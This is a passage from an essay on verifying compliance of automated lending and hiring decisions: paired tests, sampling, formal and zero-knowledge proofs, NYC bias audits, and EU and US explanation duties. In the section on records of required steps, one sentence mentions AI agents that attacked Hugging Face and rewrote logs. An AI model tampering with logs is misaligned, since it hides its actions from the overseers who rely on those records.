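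The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms. One good reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer can refuse only the people whose files reach her, but if several banks use the same model, everyone it disfavours could be refused by all of them. Another reason is Ashton's point that people's skill at reading one another doesn't carry over to software.

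Zerilli and colleagues are right that a system shouldn't be disqualified because its inner workings are only partly explained, since nobody can fully explain a person's either. But the comparison doesn't justify a bank's relying on its model's stated reasons. Courts that suspect discrimination look beyond the stated reason, and Birch would not clear a loan officer accused of avoiding district A just because she denied it. Birch has even less excuse for accepting the model's explanation without testing it, because it can rerun the second applicant's file with a different address.

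## How compliance with a policy can be verified

A single case can show that a lender breached a policy, but it can't prove compliance with most policies, because they cover every applicant or the whole process by which the lender decides. Suppose Birch reruns the second applicant's file with an address outside district A. If the model approves her, the bank has breached the policy that the district must never change an outcome. If it refuses her again, Birch knows only that the address didn't change her outcome.

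### Four kinds of policy

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the kind of policy. Most rules about automated decisions belong to one of four kinds.

| Kind of policy | Example for a lender | What proves a breach | What proves compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden input | The district must never change an outcome | One applicant whose result changes with the district | The same result for every applicant at any address |
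| Limit on outcomes | The approval rate in district A must be at least four-fifths of the rate elsewhere | The approval rates of both groups | The approval rates of both groups |
| Required step | A member of staff must review every refusal | One refusal that nobody reviewed | A reliable record of a review for every refusal |
| Standard | The lender must treat applicants reasonably | Conduct that a court or regulator judges unreasonable | Evidence about all the relevant conduct, and someone's judgment of it |

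One law can combine several kinds of rule. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. They restrict inputs by forbidding employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. They also ban uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and require employers to tell employees when using AI for certain purposes.

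The lender from the earlier sections breaches both the policy on inputs and the policy on outcomes. If the eight kinds of application are equally common, it approves half of the applicants from outside district A and a quarter of those from inside it. No explanation of a single refusal could show this difference, because an approval rate describes a group.

A lender can also comply with one of these policies while breaching the other. If it approved everyone with a sufficient income, the district would never change an outcome. But if 60% of applicants elsewhere and only 40% of those in district A had a sufficient income, the approval rate in the district would be two-thirds of the rate elsewhere, which is too low. The lender could correct this by accepting lower incomes from district A, but then the district would change outcomes. An auditor therefore has to know which policy she is checking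 before collecting evidence.

A standard such as "reasonable" is the hardest to verify because someone must decide what it requires in each case before anyone can test for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanations suit such incompletely specified problems. They regard mathematical guarantees as the best evidence when people can state both the problem and the solution formally, which they consider rare. They recommend statistics when people can define the outcomes completely and can accept waiting for a few bad ones. A regulator judging whether a lender acted reasonably may learn something from its explanations, but she will also want the records that bear on its good faith.

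### Changing only the district

The simplest check on a forbidden input is a paired test. The auditor submits two applications that differ only in the district and compares the results. The lender's other two features, income and credit history, have four possible combinations, so four pairs cover every possible application. Three pairs give matching results, but the two applications with a sufficient income and a short credit history get different results, which proves that the lender breached the policy.

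Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 536,870,912 pairs. A computer that tested a thousand of them per second would need about six days, which an auditor might accept. With 60 features, it would need about 18 million years. Real applications also contain numbers such as income, which can take thousands of values.

A lender can avoid most of this work if its policy covers only people who apply. It can run every application twice, once with the district changed, before it sends out the decision. This would find every breach among its real applicants and take only one extra calculation per application. (A language model would need several runs of each version.) The extra computation is trivial for a small loan model, so a lender with such a policy has little excuse for not doing this.

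A model that uses a proxy can pass every paired test. If Birch's retrained model uses the nearest branch in place of the address, changing the district in the file doesn't change the decision, but the model still refuses people who live there. The auditor could change the branch together with the district, but then she has to decide what else would be different if the applicant lived elsewhere, which no testing procedure can settle. The applicant's rent would probably be different, and perhaps the applicant's job.

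Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that removing a protected characteristic from the data does not stop a system from reconstructing it through proxies. They want the law to let developers collect such characteristics solely for checking, because developers cannot look for proxies for a characteristic they have not measured.

### What a random sample can show

An auditor who can't test every application can draw a random sample of real ones and run a paired test on each. Suppose she tests 3,000 and the district changes none of the results. If the district mattered in a share *p* of all applications, the chance of finding nothing would be

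(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which is just under 5% when *p* is 0.1%. She can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 0.1%. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests, so she would need about 30,000 tests to bring it down to 0.01%.

For a lender that handles a million applications a year, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to a thousand decisions that depend on the applicant's address. The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, and only if she chose the applications at random. A clean result from last year's files is weak evidence about a model the lender has since retrained, and a sample the lender selected is much weaker evidence than a random one.

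A rule that always works against a small group can also produce a low overall rate. If only one applicant in 2,000 has a sufficient income and a short credit history, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no such applicants. The lender's rule would then pass the audit, although it refuses every such applicant who lives in district A. An auditor who suspects that a rule works against a particular group should draw a separate sample from that group.

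Verifying a limit on outcomes also requires a large sample. Suppose the auditor examines 1,000 applications from each of two groups and finds that the lender approved half of each. The true gap between the approval rates could still be as large as about 4.4 percentage points in either direction. The sample is large enough to rule out a large disparity, but not to verify compliance with a policy that allows a gap of only two points. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, such statistics also can't establish who was at fault in any particular decision.

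### Proving a property for every application

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, rather than testing inputs individually. The lender's scorecard is simple enough to verify by hand. It gives 20 points for an address outside district A, and applicants need at least 70 points for approval. The address can therefore change the result only if the other features add up to at least 50 points but fewer than 70. A sufficient income with a short history gives exactly 50, so the scorecard violates the policy.

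With a cut-off of 80, a violation would require the other features to give at least 60 points but fewer than 80. Their only possible totals are 0, 30, 50 and 80, none of which is in that range, so the lender complies. A program can search the possible totals of a scorecard with 30 features in the same way, without checking half a billion pairs.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has more conceivable on-off patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron, which lets them rule out huge numbers of patterns at once.

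Katz, Barrett and colleagues used their program *Reluplex* (2017) to prove properties of networks of that size, which researchers had trained to help aircraft avoid collisions. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but typically only to prove that tiny changes to one picture will not change its label. A proof of compliance with a policy about districts must cover all applicants, a much larger range of inputs. Biswas and Rajan developed *Fairify* (2023) to check for this kind of fairness and tried it on 25 small networks trained on data such as credit and census records. Nothing comparable exists for a language model with billions of parameters, so a lender that wants a proof is better off with a scorecard or a small network.

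Even a complete proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Birch's model that uses the nearest branch would pass, since the address never changes its output. A proof also applies only to the model that the verifier examined, and the lender might make its decisions with a different one.

### Showing which model made the decision

Applicants could check which model a lender used if the lender published it, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. Cryptographic commitments combined with zero-knowledge proofs can let applicants check which model was used without the lender publishing it.

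To commit to a model, the lender feeds the model file and a random number into a standard program and publishes the short code it produces. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender can't find a different model that produces the same code. If a court later orders the lender to hand over the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the lender has not switched models.

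A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. Such an insurer could proceed as follows:

1. It commits to its model.
2. An auditor checks the model's accuracy or fairness through a zero-knowledge proof and certifies the commitment.
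3. For each claim, the insurer sends the customer its decision and a proof that the committed model produced this result from her data.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

The customer's software can check the result without repeating the model's calculation. The insurer's software expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, which are curves of limited complexity. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials also meet at only a limited number of points. If the insurer claimed a false result, its curve would differ from the correct one, and checking a point picked at random from an enormous range would almost certainly reveal the difference.

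Producing such a proof takes a lot of time and memory. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured zkGPT, an existing system that proves outputs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Running the model on 64 tokens (short pieces of text) took 94.55 milliseconds on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving the result took 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long, and used up to 240.5 gigabytes of memory. For 256 tokens, peak memory rose to 532.4 gigabytes.

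Their own system splits the calculation into parts and proves them at the same time. To stop anyone from changing the values that pass from one part to the next, it commits to those values and uses the same commitment in both proofs. This made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. Even so, a proof would take more than 200 times as long as the calculation, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. A bank that decides loans with a large language model can't realistically prove each decision this way yet. A scorecard requires so little calculation that proving time should not be an obstacle.

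Researchers have extended these methods from decisions to training. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof that a model was trained on a committed dataset with XGBoost, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the provider first commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data and model, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. Another system, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint. According to the survey, proofs of training are substantially harder than proofs of individual results.

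A proof of training could help distinguish Birch from Alder. If a bank proves that its declared training program produced the rule from the committed records, then nobody edited the rule by hand afterwards. But like retraining the model, such a proof would not rule out that a manager chose the records or inputs to exclude the group.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how well a language model performs, prevents a developer from claiming a score that its committed model does not achieve on a public test set. But Luck and colleagues show that a model certified on test data its provider already knew can perform far worse on fresh cases. They recommend auditing with data independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means collecting new cases for each audit.

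Most importantly, a lender can prove that it followed a bad rule. The lender from the earlier sections could commit to its rule and send the second applicant a proof that the rule refused her. The proof would rule out a secret exception in her case, but the decision would still breach the policy, and the income on file could still be wrong. A regulator could also require the lender to prove, for each decision, that the result would have been the same at any other address. The lender could not produce this proof for the second applicant, and the regulator would notice that it was missing. Requiring such proofs seems the most promising use of the technique for a policy about inputs, because it covers every real decision without disclosing the model.

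### Records of required steps

If a lender's policy requires staff to review every refusal, no test of the model can show that they did so. The usual evidence is a log, a file in which software records what happened and when. An auditor should begin by comparing the log with the list of refusals. If the lender refused 1,000 people and the log contains 900 reviews, at least 100 refusals have no recorded review.

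Whoever controls a log can usually rewrite it, as some of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Lenders can guard against this by sending each entry straight to a separate system that neither their staff nor their software can edit. They can also publish a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, so that any later change can be detected. Neither safeguard helps if an entry was false when it was recorded.

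An accurate log still shows only that a step took place. If it records that an employee confirmed 400 refusals in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each. The lender has complied with a policy that requires a review, but not with one that requires a careful review. The times in the log are good evidence of whether reviews were careful, as is the number of refusals that reviewers reversed.

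### The access auditors need

Each of these checks requires a different kind of access.

| What the auditor can use | What she can check |
|---|---|
| Past decisions, with each applicant's group | Limits on outcomes |
| The ability to submit test applications | Whether changing an input changes results, in the cases she tries |
| The model itself | Whether a property holds for all inputs, if the model is small enough |
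| Training data, code, logs and internal documents | Required steps, and how a feature came to be in the model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that submitting inputs and reading outputs is not enough, and that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internal workings and the documents, code and data from its development. Submitting applications may be enough to check a policy about one input to a loan model, but an auditor who can see the scorecard would know immediately to test people whose other features give between 50 and 70 points.

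Access also has to be planned in advance. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems don't automatically record their decisions, so developers have to design them to store the data an examiner would need to reconstruct and probe a decision later.

Outside access becomes much less valuable if a firm is determined to cheat. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider an auditor who checks a limited number of decisions, *B*, after which the firm may deploy any model that agrees with the audited one on those cases. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates, and prove that the firm can always increase this gap by at least

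(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *s* is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the firm reversed them.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the audited model approves half of each, so *N* is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 decisions, the gap could grow from zero to at least 80 percentage points. With 900 checks, it could still reach 10 points. These figures are for the best possible choice of cases, so choosing more cleverly can't lower them. Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, for sufficiently flexible models, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't do better than random sampling.

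These are worst cases that assume the firm can deploy any model. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary classifiers on student performance data, the gap grew by less than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced it further. The result also assumes that the firm can change its model after the audit. A commitment with a proof for each decision would prevent such a change, and an auditor who keeps sampling real decisions has a good chance of noticing it, so a single audit before deployment protects applicants least.

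### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144, which makes audits compulsory. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

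The audits compare how people of different sexes and racial groups fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main measure, the impact ratio, with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb.

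Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, according to DCWP's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 therefore complies with the law as fully as one that publishes 1.0.

The ratios can also be misleading. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in six with only 100 people in each group. Missing data can matter even more. If another 20 applicants, all women, had not stated their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule, depending on what the missing data might contain.

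For tools that score candidates, the audits report how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have equal rates by this measure but still invite one group far more often than another. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that combine data in opaque ways or use test data inappropriately. They cite interviews in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed.

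The audits were hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They knew of no public register kept by the city, and some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

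That gap does not prove that most employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, explains that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit broke the law or concluded that it did not apply. As Gerchick and colleagues report, Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are generally fair, since employers with bad results had more reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

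The city has done little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, staff and technical expertise, and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus under its new commissioner.

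Hiring more inspectors could help find employers that skipped a required audit, but Local Law 144 would not let them penalise an employer because its audit revealed a large disparity. A rejected applicant would have to rely on another law, such as New York State's Human Rights Law, which has expressly covered unintentional discriminatory effects since an amendment signed in December 2025. A published impact ratio of 0.3 would be useful initial evidence for such a claim.

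## What the law requires an explanation to do

Most legal duties to explain require an organisation to tell one person about one decision, whereas Local Law 144 makes employers publish figures about groups of candidates. The European Union has duties of the first kind in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its AI Act and its new Consumer Credit Directive, and the United States has one in Regulation B. All four laws mainly concern what caused a decision, although the term in Regulation B is "reasons". None requires a lender to prove to an applicant that it complied with the law or with its own policy.

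### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, or had at least failed to explain properly why it couldn't. That decision was final, but it didn't settle what the company had to disclose. When CK tried to enforce it, a court in Vienna put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

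In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation serves the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, which people can hardly do without knowing how the company reached them.

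The words "actually applied" mean that the company must disclose what caused its decision. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of her address, then justifies the refusal with a sound argument about her credit history, has not described the procedure it applied. The judgment does not require the company to show that its procedure was lawful or sensible.

The CJEU also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for the GDPR in 2017. The judgment offers this only as one form of explanation that a court could accept, although the commentary on CK's case presents it as something every explanation must contain. The commentary's reading would require a company to say how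 much each piece of data mattered, while one well-chosen counterfactual might be enough on the more cautious reading.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU did not accept that this justified an outright refusal, and datenrecht.ch notes that blanket exclusions are unlawful. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

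This procedure could reveal more about compliance than the explanation itself. If the lender from the earlier sections claimed that its three-feature rule was a secret, it would have to show the rule, and therefore the breach, to an official. But the official's task is to decide what the applicant may see, and a busy authority may not check the rule against a policy that nobody has complained about.

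In an earlier case, the 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU determined who owes the explanation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when a decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's decision counted, as a credit agency could argue, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank, which may know only the score, could not give a useful one.

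### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Many decisions are only partly automated. A loan officer may read a model's recommendation, look at the file and then decide for herself. The GDPR right may not cover her decision, but Article 86 of the AI Act can.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. If a deployer uses such a system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

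Article 86 concerns the deployer's decision, which can involve more than the model's output. If the officer followed the recommendation partly because she distrusted the applicant's employer, her distrust was arguably a main element of the decision. Article 86 may therefore sometimes require a person's motivating reasons as well as an account of what the software did. An explanation program can't supply those reasons.

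The AI Act deals with compliance mostly through duties other than explaining decisions to the people affected. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of explanation. The first two require providers to prepare technical documentation about how a high-risk system works and performs, and to give deployers instructions for interpreting its output. Only the third, under Article 86, is for the people affected. An auditor would learn far more about compliance from the first two.

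It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply, but on its face the right it grants already exists. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to give companies more time. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone from its original date of 2 August 2026. The law firm guide A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that everything not postponed applies from that date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged.

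Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also postponed, so until December 2027 a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but that list has effect only through Article 6.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a company put a high-risk system on the market or into service before Chapter III's date of application, the AI Act applies to the system's operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. (The act's outright bans are an exception, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) That date is December 2027 for systems that help to refuse loans, so all those in use today predate it. Most applicants therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before then, and a private lender that keeps its old model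 may not owe them an explanation even afterwards. Lenders retrain their models regularly, but it is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. A court could read these provisions more in applicants' favour, particularly because the amendment's stated aim is to give companies time to prepare for technical requirements, and delaying the right to an explanation does little to help with that.

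Under its recitals, the act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It could therefore apply to the rule that Birch's learning algorithm derived, but not to an identical rule that someone wrote entirely by hand. The GDPR doesn't make this distinction.

### Consumer credit in Europe

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. That seems too broad. The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover a self-employed person who wants a business loan. It doesn't cover ordinary mortgages either.

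From 20 November 2026, the directive applies through national laws to the loans it covers. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment if it involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of that processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask a person to review the result. Unlike the GDPR, the directive gives her these rights even if the decision was only partly automated, and she doesn't have to show that the lender relied heavily on a score.

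Górski considers the words "logic", "significance" and "effects" too vague. They could require anything from a bare statement that the bank used AI to a set of formulas. Both extremes are hard to defend after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The directive's wording is so similar to the GDPR's that courts will probably interpret the two together.

The same article also limits the information a lender may use to assess a consumer. The information must be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate, and it must concern the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The district where a consumer lives does not obviously qualify. The second applicant, who has a sufficient income, a short credit history and an address in district A, might therefore have a stronger complaint under this rule than under the lender's own policy, but only if she finds out that the lender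 used her address. From an explanation, she could learn this and know which rule to invoke. The lender would then have to defend its use of the address with other evidence, such as repayment records.

### Specific reasons in the United States

For about half a century, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Regulation B requires them to give an applicant the specific, principal reasons, or to tell her she can ask for them. They can't simply write that she failed their internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

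This is again a duty to disclose causes, despite the word "reasons". Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so Regulation B requires even less justification than the European rules.

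The commentary also describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the principal reasons. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for only those applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

The lender's scorecard shows how much this choice can matter. It gives 50 points for sufficient income, 30 for a long history and 20 for an address outside district A, and applicants need at least 70 to be approved. The second applicant has 50. If all eight kinds of application are equally common, her shortfalls are as follows.

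| Compared with | Shortfall on credit history | Shortfall on address | Reason that ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15 | 10 | Credit history |
| Applicants with exactly 70 points | 0 | 20 | Address |
| Applicants with 70 or 80 points | 15 | 10 | Credit history |

Applicants with exactly 70 points also have a short credit history, so comparing against them leaves the address as the only reason. Whether 80 points is "slightly above" 70 determines whether the lender has to put the address first. These shortfalls are the score's SHAP values with the sign reversed, so a lender can exploit the choice of comparison group just as easily. But a regulator can at least ask the lender which method it used and apply that method to every refusal.

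The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it wrote that a lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It also warned, much as Rudin does, that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that relies on them must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

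The second circular, from 2023, dealt with the CFPB's sample form, which lists common reasons for a lender to tick. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, a lender that ticks "insufficient income" would probably break the law. The sample form has an entry for limited credit experience but none for the applicant's neighborhood. A lender that fills it in mechanically could easily name the second applicant's credit history and leave out her address.

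The circulars interpret Regulation B without adding to it. The CFPB could withdraw them, and lenders would still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons.

### Explanation or justification

Lawyers disagree about whether the output of tools such as SHAP can satisfy these duties. Górski calls explanations limited to technical details a "regulatory fiction", because they let a company appear transparent without telling people anything they can use. He cites experiments in which researchers showed lawyers texts and marked the parts that had most influenced a classifier. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the markings. He also cites a survey suggesting that banks use explanations mainly to improve their models.

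He interprets the right to an explanation as already including a right to both technical information and a legal justification of the kind a judge gives. He compares a bank that uses a credit agency with a judge who consults an expert. A Polish judge may follow the expert's opinion, but she can't justify her judgment just by noting that an expert gave an opinion.

This has some official support. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, call for companies to explain which categories of data they use and why they consider them pertinent. Explaining why the data is pertinent means justifying its use. A lender that had to explain why an applicant's district was pertinent would have to defend the practice or drop it. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated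 decision.

Earlier court rulings had required less. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a company disclose only how much weight each factor carried overall, not what had decided the individual case, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. The CJEU's adviser in the SCHUFA case wanted companies to disclose both. The CJEU now requires an explanation of how the company actually used the person's own data, so overall weights alone are probably no longer enough.

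The same judgment limits Górski's argument, because a justification can't replace information about the procedure actually applied. He is right that the two belong together, but the technical information has to come first, and the justification has to address the factors it reveals. This matters for his plan to have language models write the justifications from the case file and the results of technical explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to constrain them. If the tools missed the address, the language model would write a persuasive letter about credit history, and the applicant would be worse off than with a confusing table that included the address.

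Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal scholar whose survey of the case law Górski draws on, has called the right to an explanation a "procedural sedative". The phrase suggests that the right calms people without helping them change anything. That fits someone who receives a polite explanation and cannot check it. It fits CK less well, since she used the right to bring a dispute about the company's methods to the EU's highest court. But this took years of litigation over a contract worth €10 a month, which few people would pursue.

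Other lawyers regard explanations as part of a fair trial. In a 2022 case about the screening of air passengers, the CJEU accepted that if nobody can trace why an AI system flagged someone, she may lose her right to an effective judicial remedy. The AI Act's recitals make a similar point about the rights of defence and the presumption of innocence. When a black-box system is already in use, a post-hoc explanation may be the only account of an individual result that anyone can produce. That is a good reason to give the defence an explanation, but not to let the party relying on the system choose it. Bordt and colleagues' objections to such explanations apply fully in a trial, where access to the system and an expert of its own would help the defence more.

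Sovrano and colleagues ask which properties each duty in the AI Act requires of an explanation, such as faithfulness, stability or brevity, and then score common methods from 1 to 5 on those properties. LIME, for example, gets 1 for stability because its random sampling can produce different explanations for similar cases. The counterfactual program DiCE also gets 1, for similar reasons. A formula combines the scores into one number between 0 and 1 for each method and each article of the act, which could help an engineer choose a method for a specific duty.

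The scores should be read with caution. ChatGPT produced the first version, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every score after reviewing the literature. They give exact SHAP values the top mark of 5 for including only features that influence the output. Yet SHAP attributed part of the first applicant's refusal to their address, although no change of address could have altered the decision. The researchers warn that the scores only rank methods relative to one another and do not prove legal compliance.

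Much of this disagreement comes from treating all technical explanations as alike. A program can output the statement that a different address would have led to approval, and any applicant can understand and use it. Górski's criticism is strongest against tables of weights and much weaker against a complete set of counterfactuals.

### Naming only the short credit history

Suppose the lender writes to the second applicant, "We refused your application because your credit history is too short," when her address was just as decisive. If each duty applied to her case, the letter would meet or fall short of it as follows.

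| Duty | What the lender must disclose | Would the letter be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | No, because she can't tell what other data the lender used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because the letter leaves out the system and probably a main element |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The logic of the processing and its effects on the decision | Almost certainly not |
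| Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons | Probably not |

The answer is least certain for Regulation B, because the lender could argue that her credit history lowered her score more than her address did and was therefore the principal reason. But the official commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason, and it is hard to call a factor minor when changing it alone would have reversed the decision. The lender also can't claim that naming both factors would overwhelm her, since only two counted against her.

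A lender with a good lawyer would write a better letter: "A computer assessed your income, credit history and address. With a longer credit history, you would have got the loan." The letter is accurate, and the applicant learns from it which data the lender used and how one change would have affected the result. A court that followed the CJEU's suggestion literally might therefore accept it under the GDPR, even though it doesn't mention that her address was decisive.

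The court should reject it. The CJEU based the right on people's need to contest decisions, and the lender has left out the one fact that would give her grounds to contest this one. The CJEU also referred to variations in the data the company took into account, which here include the address, and did not say the company could choose which variation to describe. Even so, the judgment doesn't expressly require companies to disclose every decisive factor, and lenders have an incentive to send letters like this until a court rules on one.

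If the lender does disclose that a different address would have led to approval, the second applicant can prove that it breached its policy. The same laws are less useful to the first applicant, whose income was insufficient. Under the GDPR, she should learn that the lender used her address. Under Regulation B, a lender that listed every factor on which she scored below average would also mention her address, although it could reasonably name only her income. Either disclosure would give her cause for suspicion, but to confirm it she would have to ask how the lender treats other people. A right to an explanation of her own refusal does not clearly entitle her to that information.

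## Who must answer for the decision

A court or regulator can often ask how the lender treats other applicants, which the first applicant can't do. Whether the lender has to answer, and what happens if its answer is bad, depends on whether anyone can hold it accountable.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about an institution. The table applies Bovens's definition to the second applicant's refusal, which a different address would have reversed.

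| Part of the relationship | At the lender | What explanation software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A forum | A court hears her complaint | Nothing |
| A duty to answer | The court can order the lender to respond | Nothing |
| Explaining conduct | The lender says how its rule came to include the district | The fact that the district changed her result |
| Justifying conduct | The lender argues that it was right to use the district | Nothing, though the lender now has to justify a particular factor |
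| Questions | The court asks who approved the rule and what they knew | Answers about how changes to an application affect the result |
| Judgment | The court decides whether the lender broke a rule | Evidence |
| Consequences | The lender pays, or has to change its rule | Nothing |

Bovens includes consequences in accountability because without them an actor is only providing information. Besides fines, a minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman who can't punish anyone can still embarrass an agency or persuade parliament to act. Openness alone is not enough for accountability. A lender that put every explanation on its website would be transparent, but it might never be questioned by anyone with the power to act on the answers.

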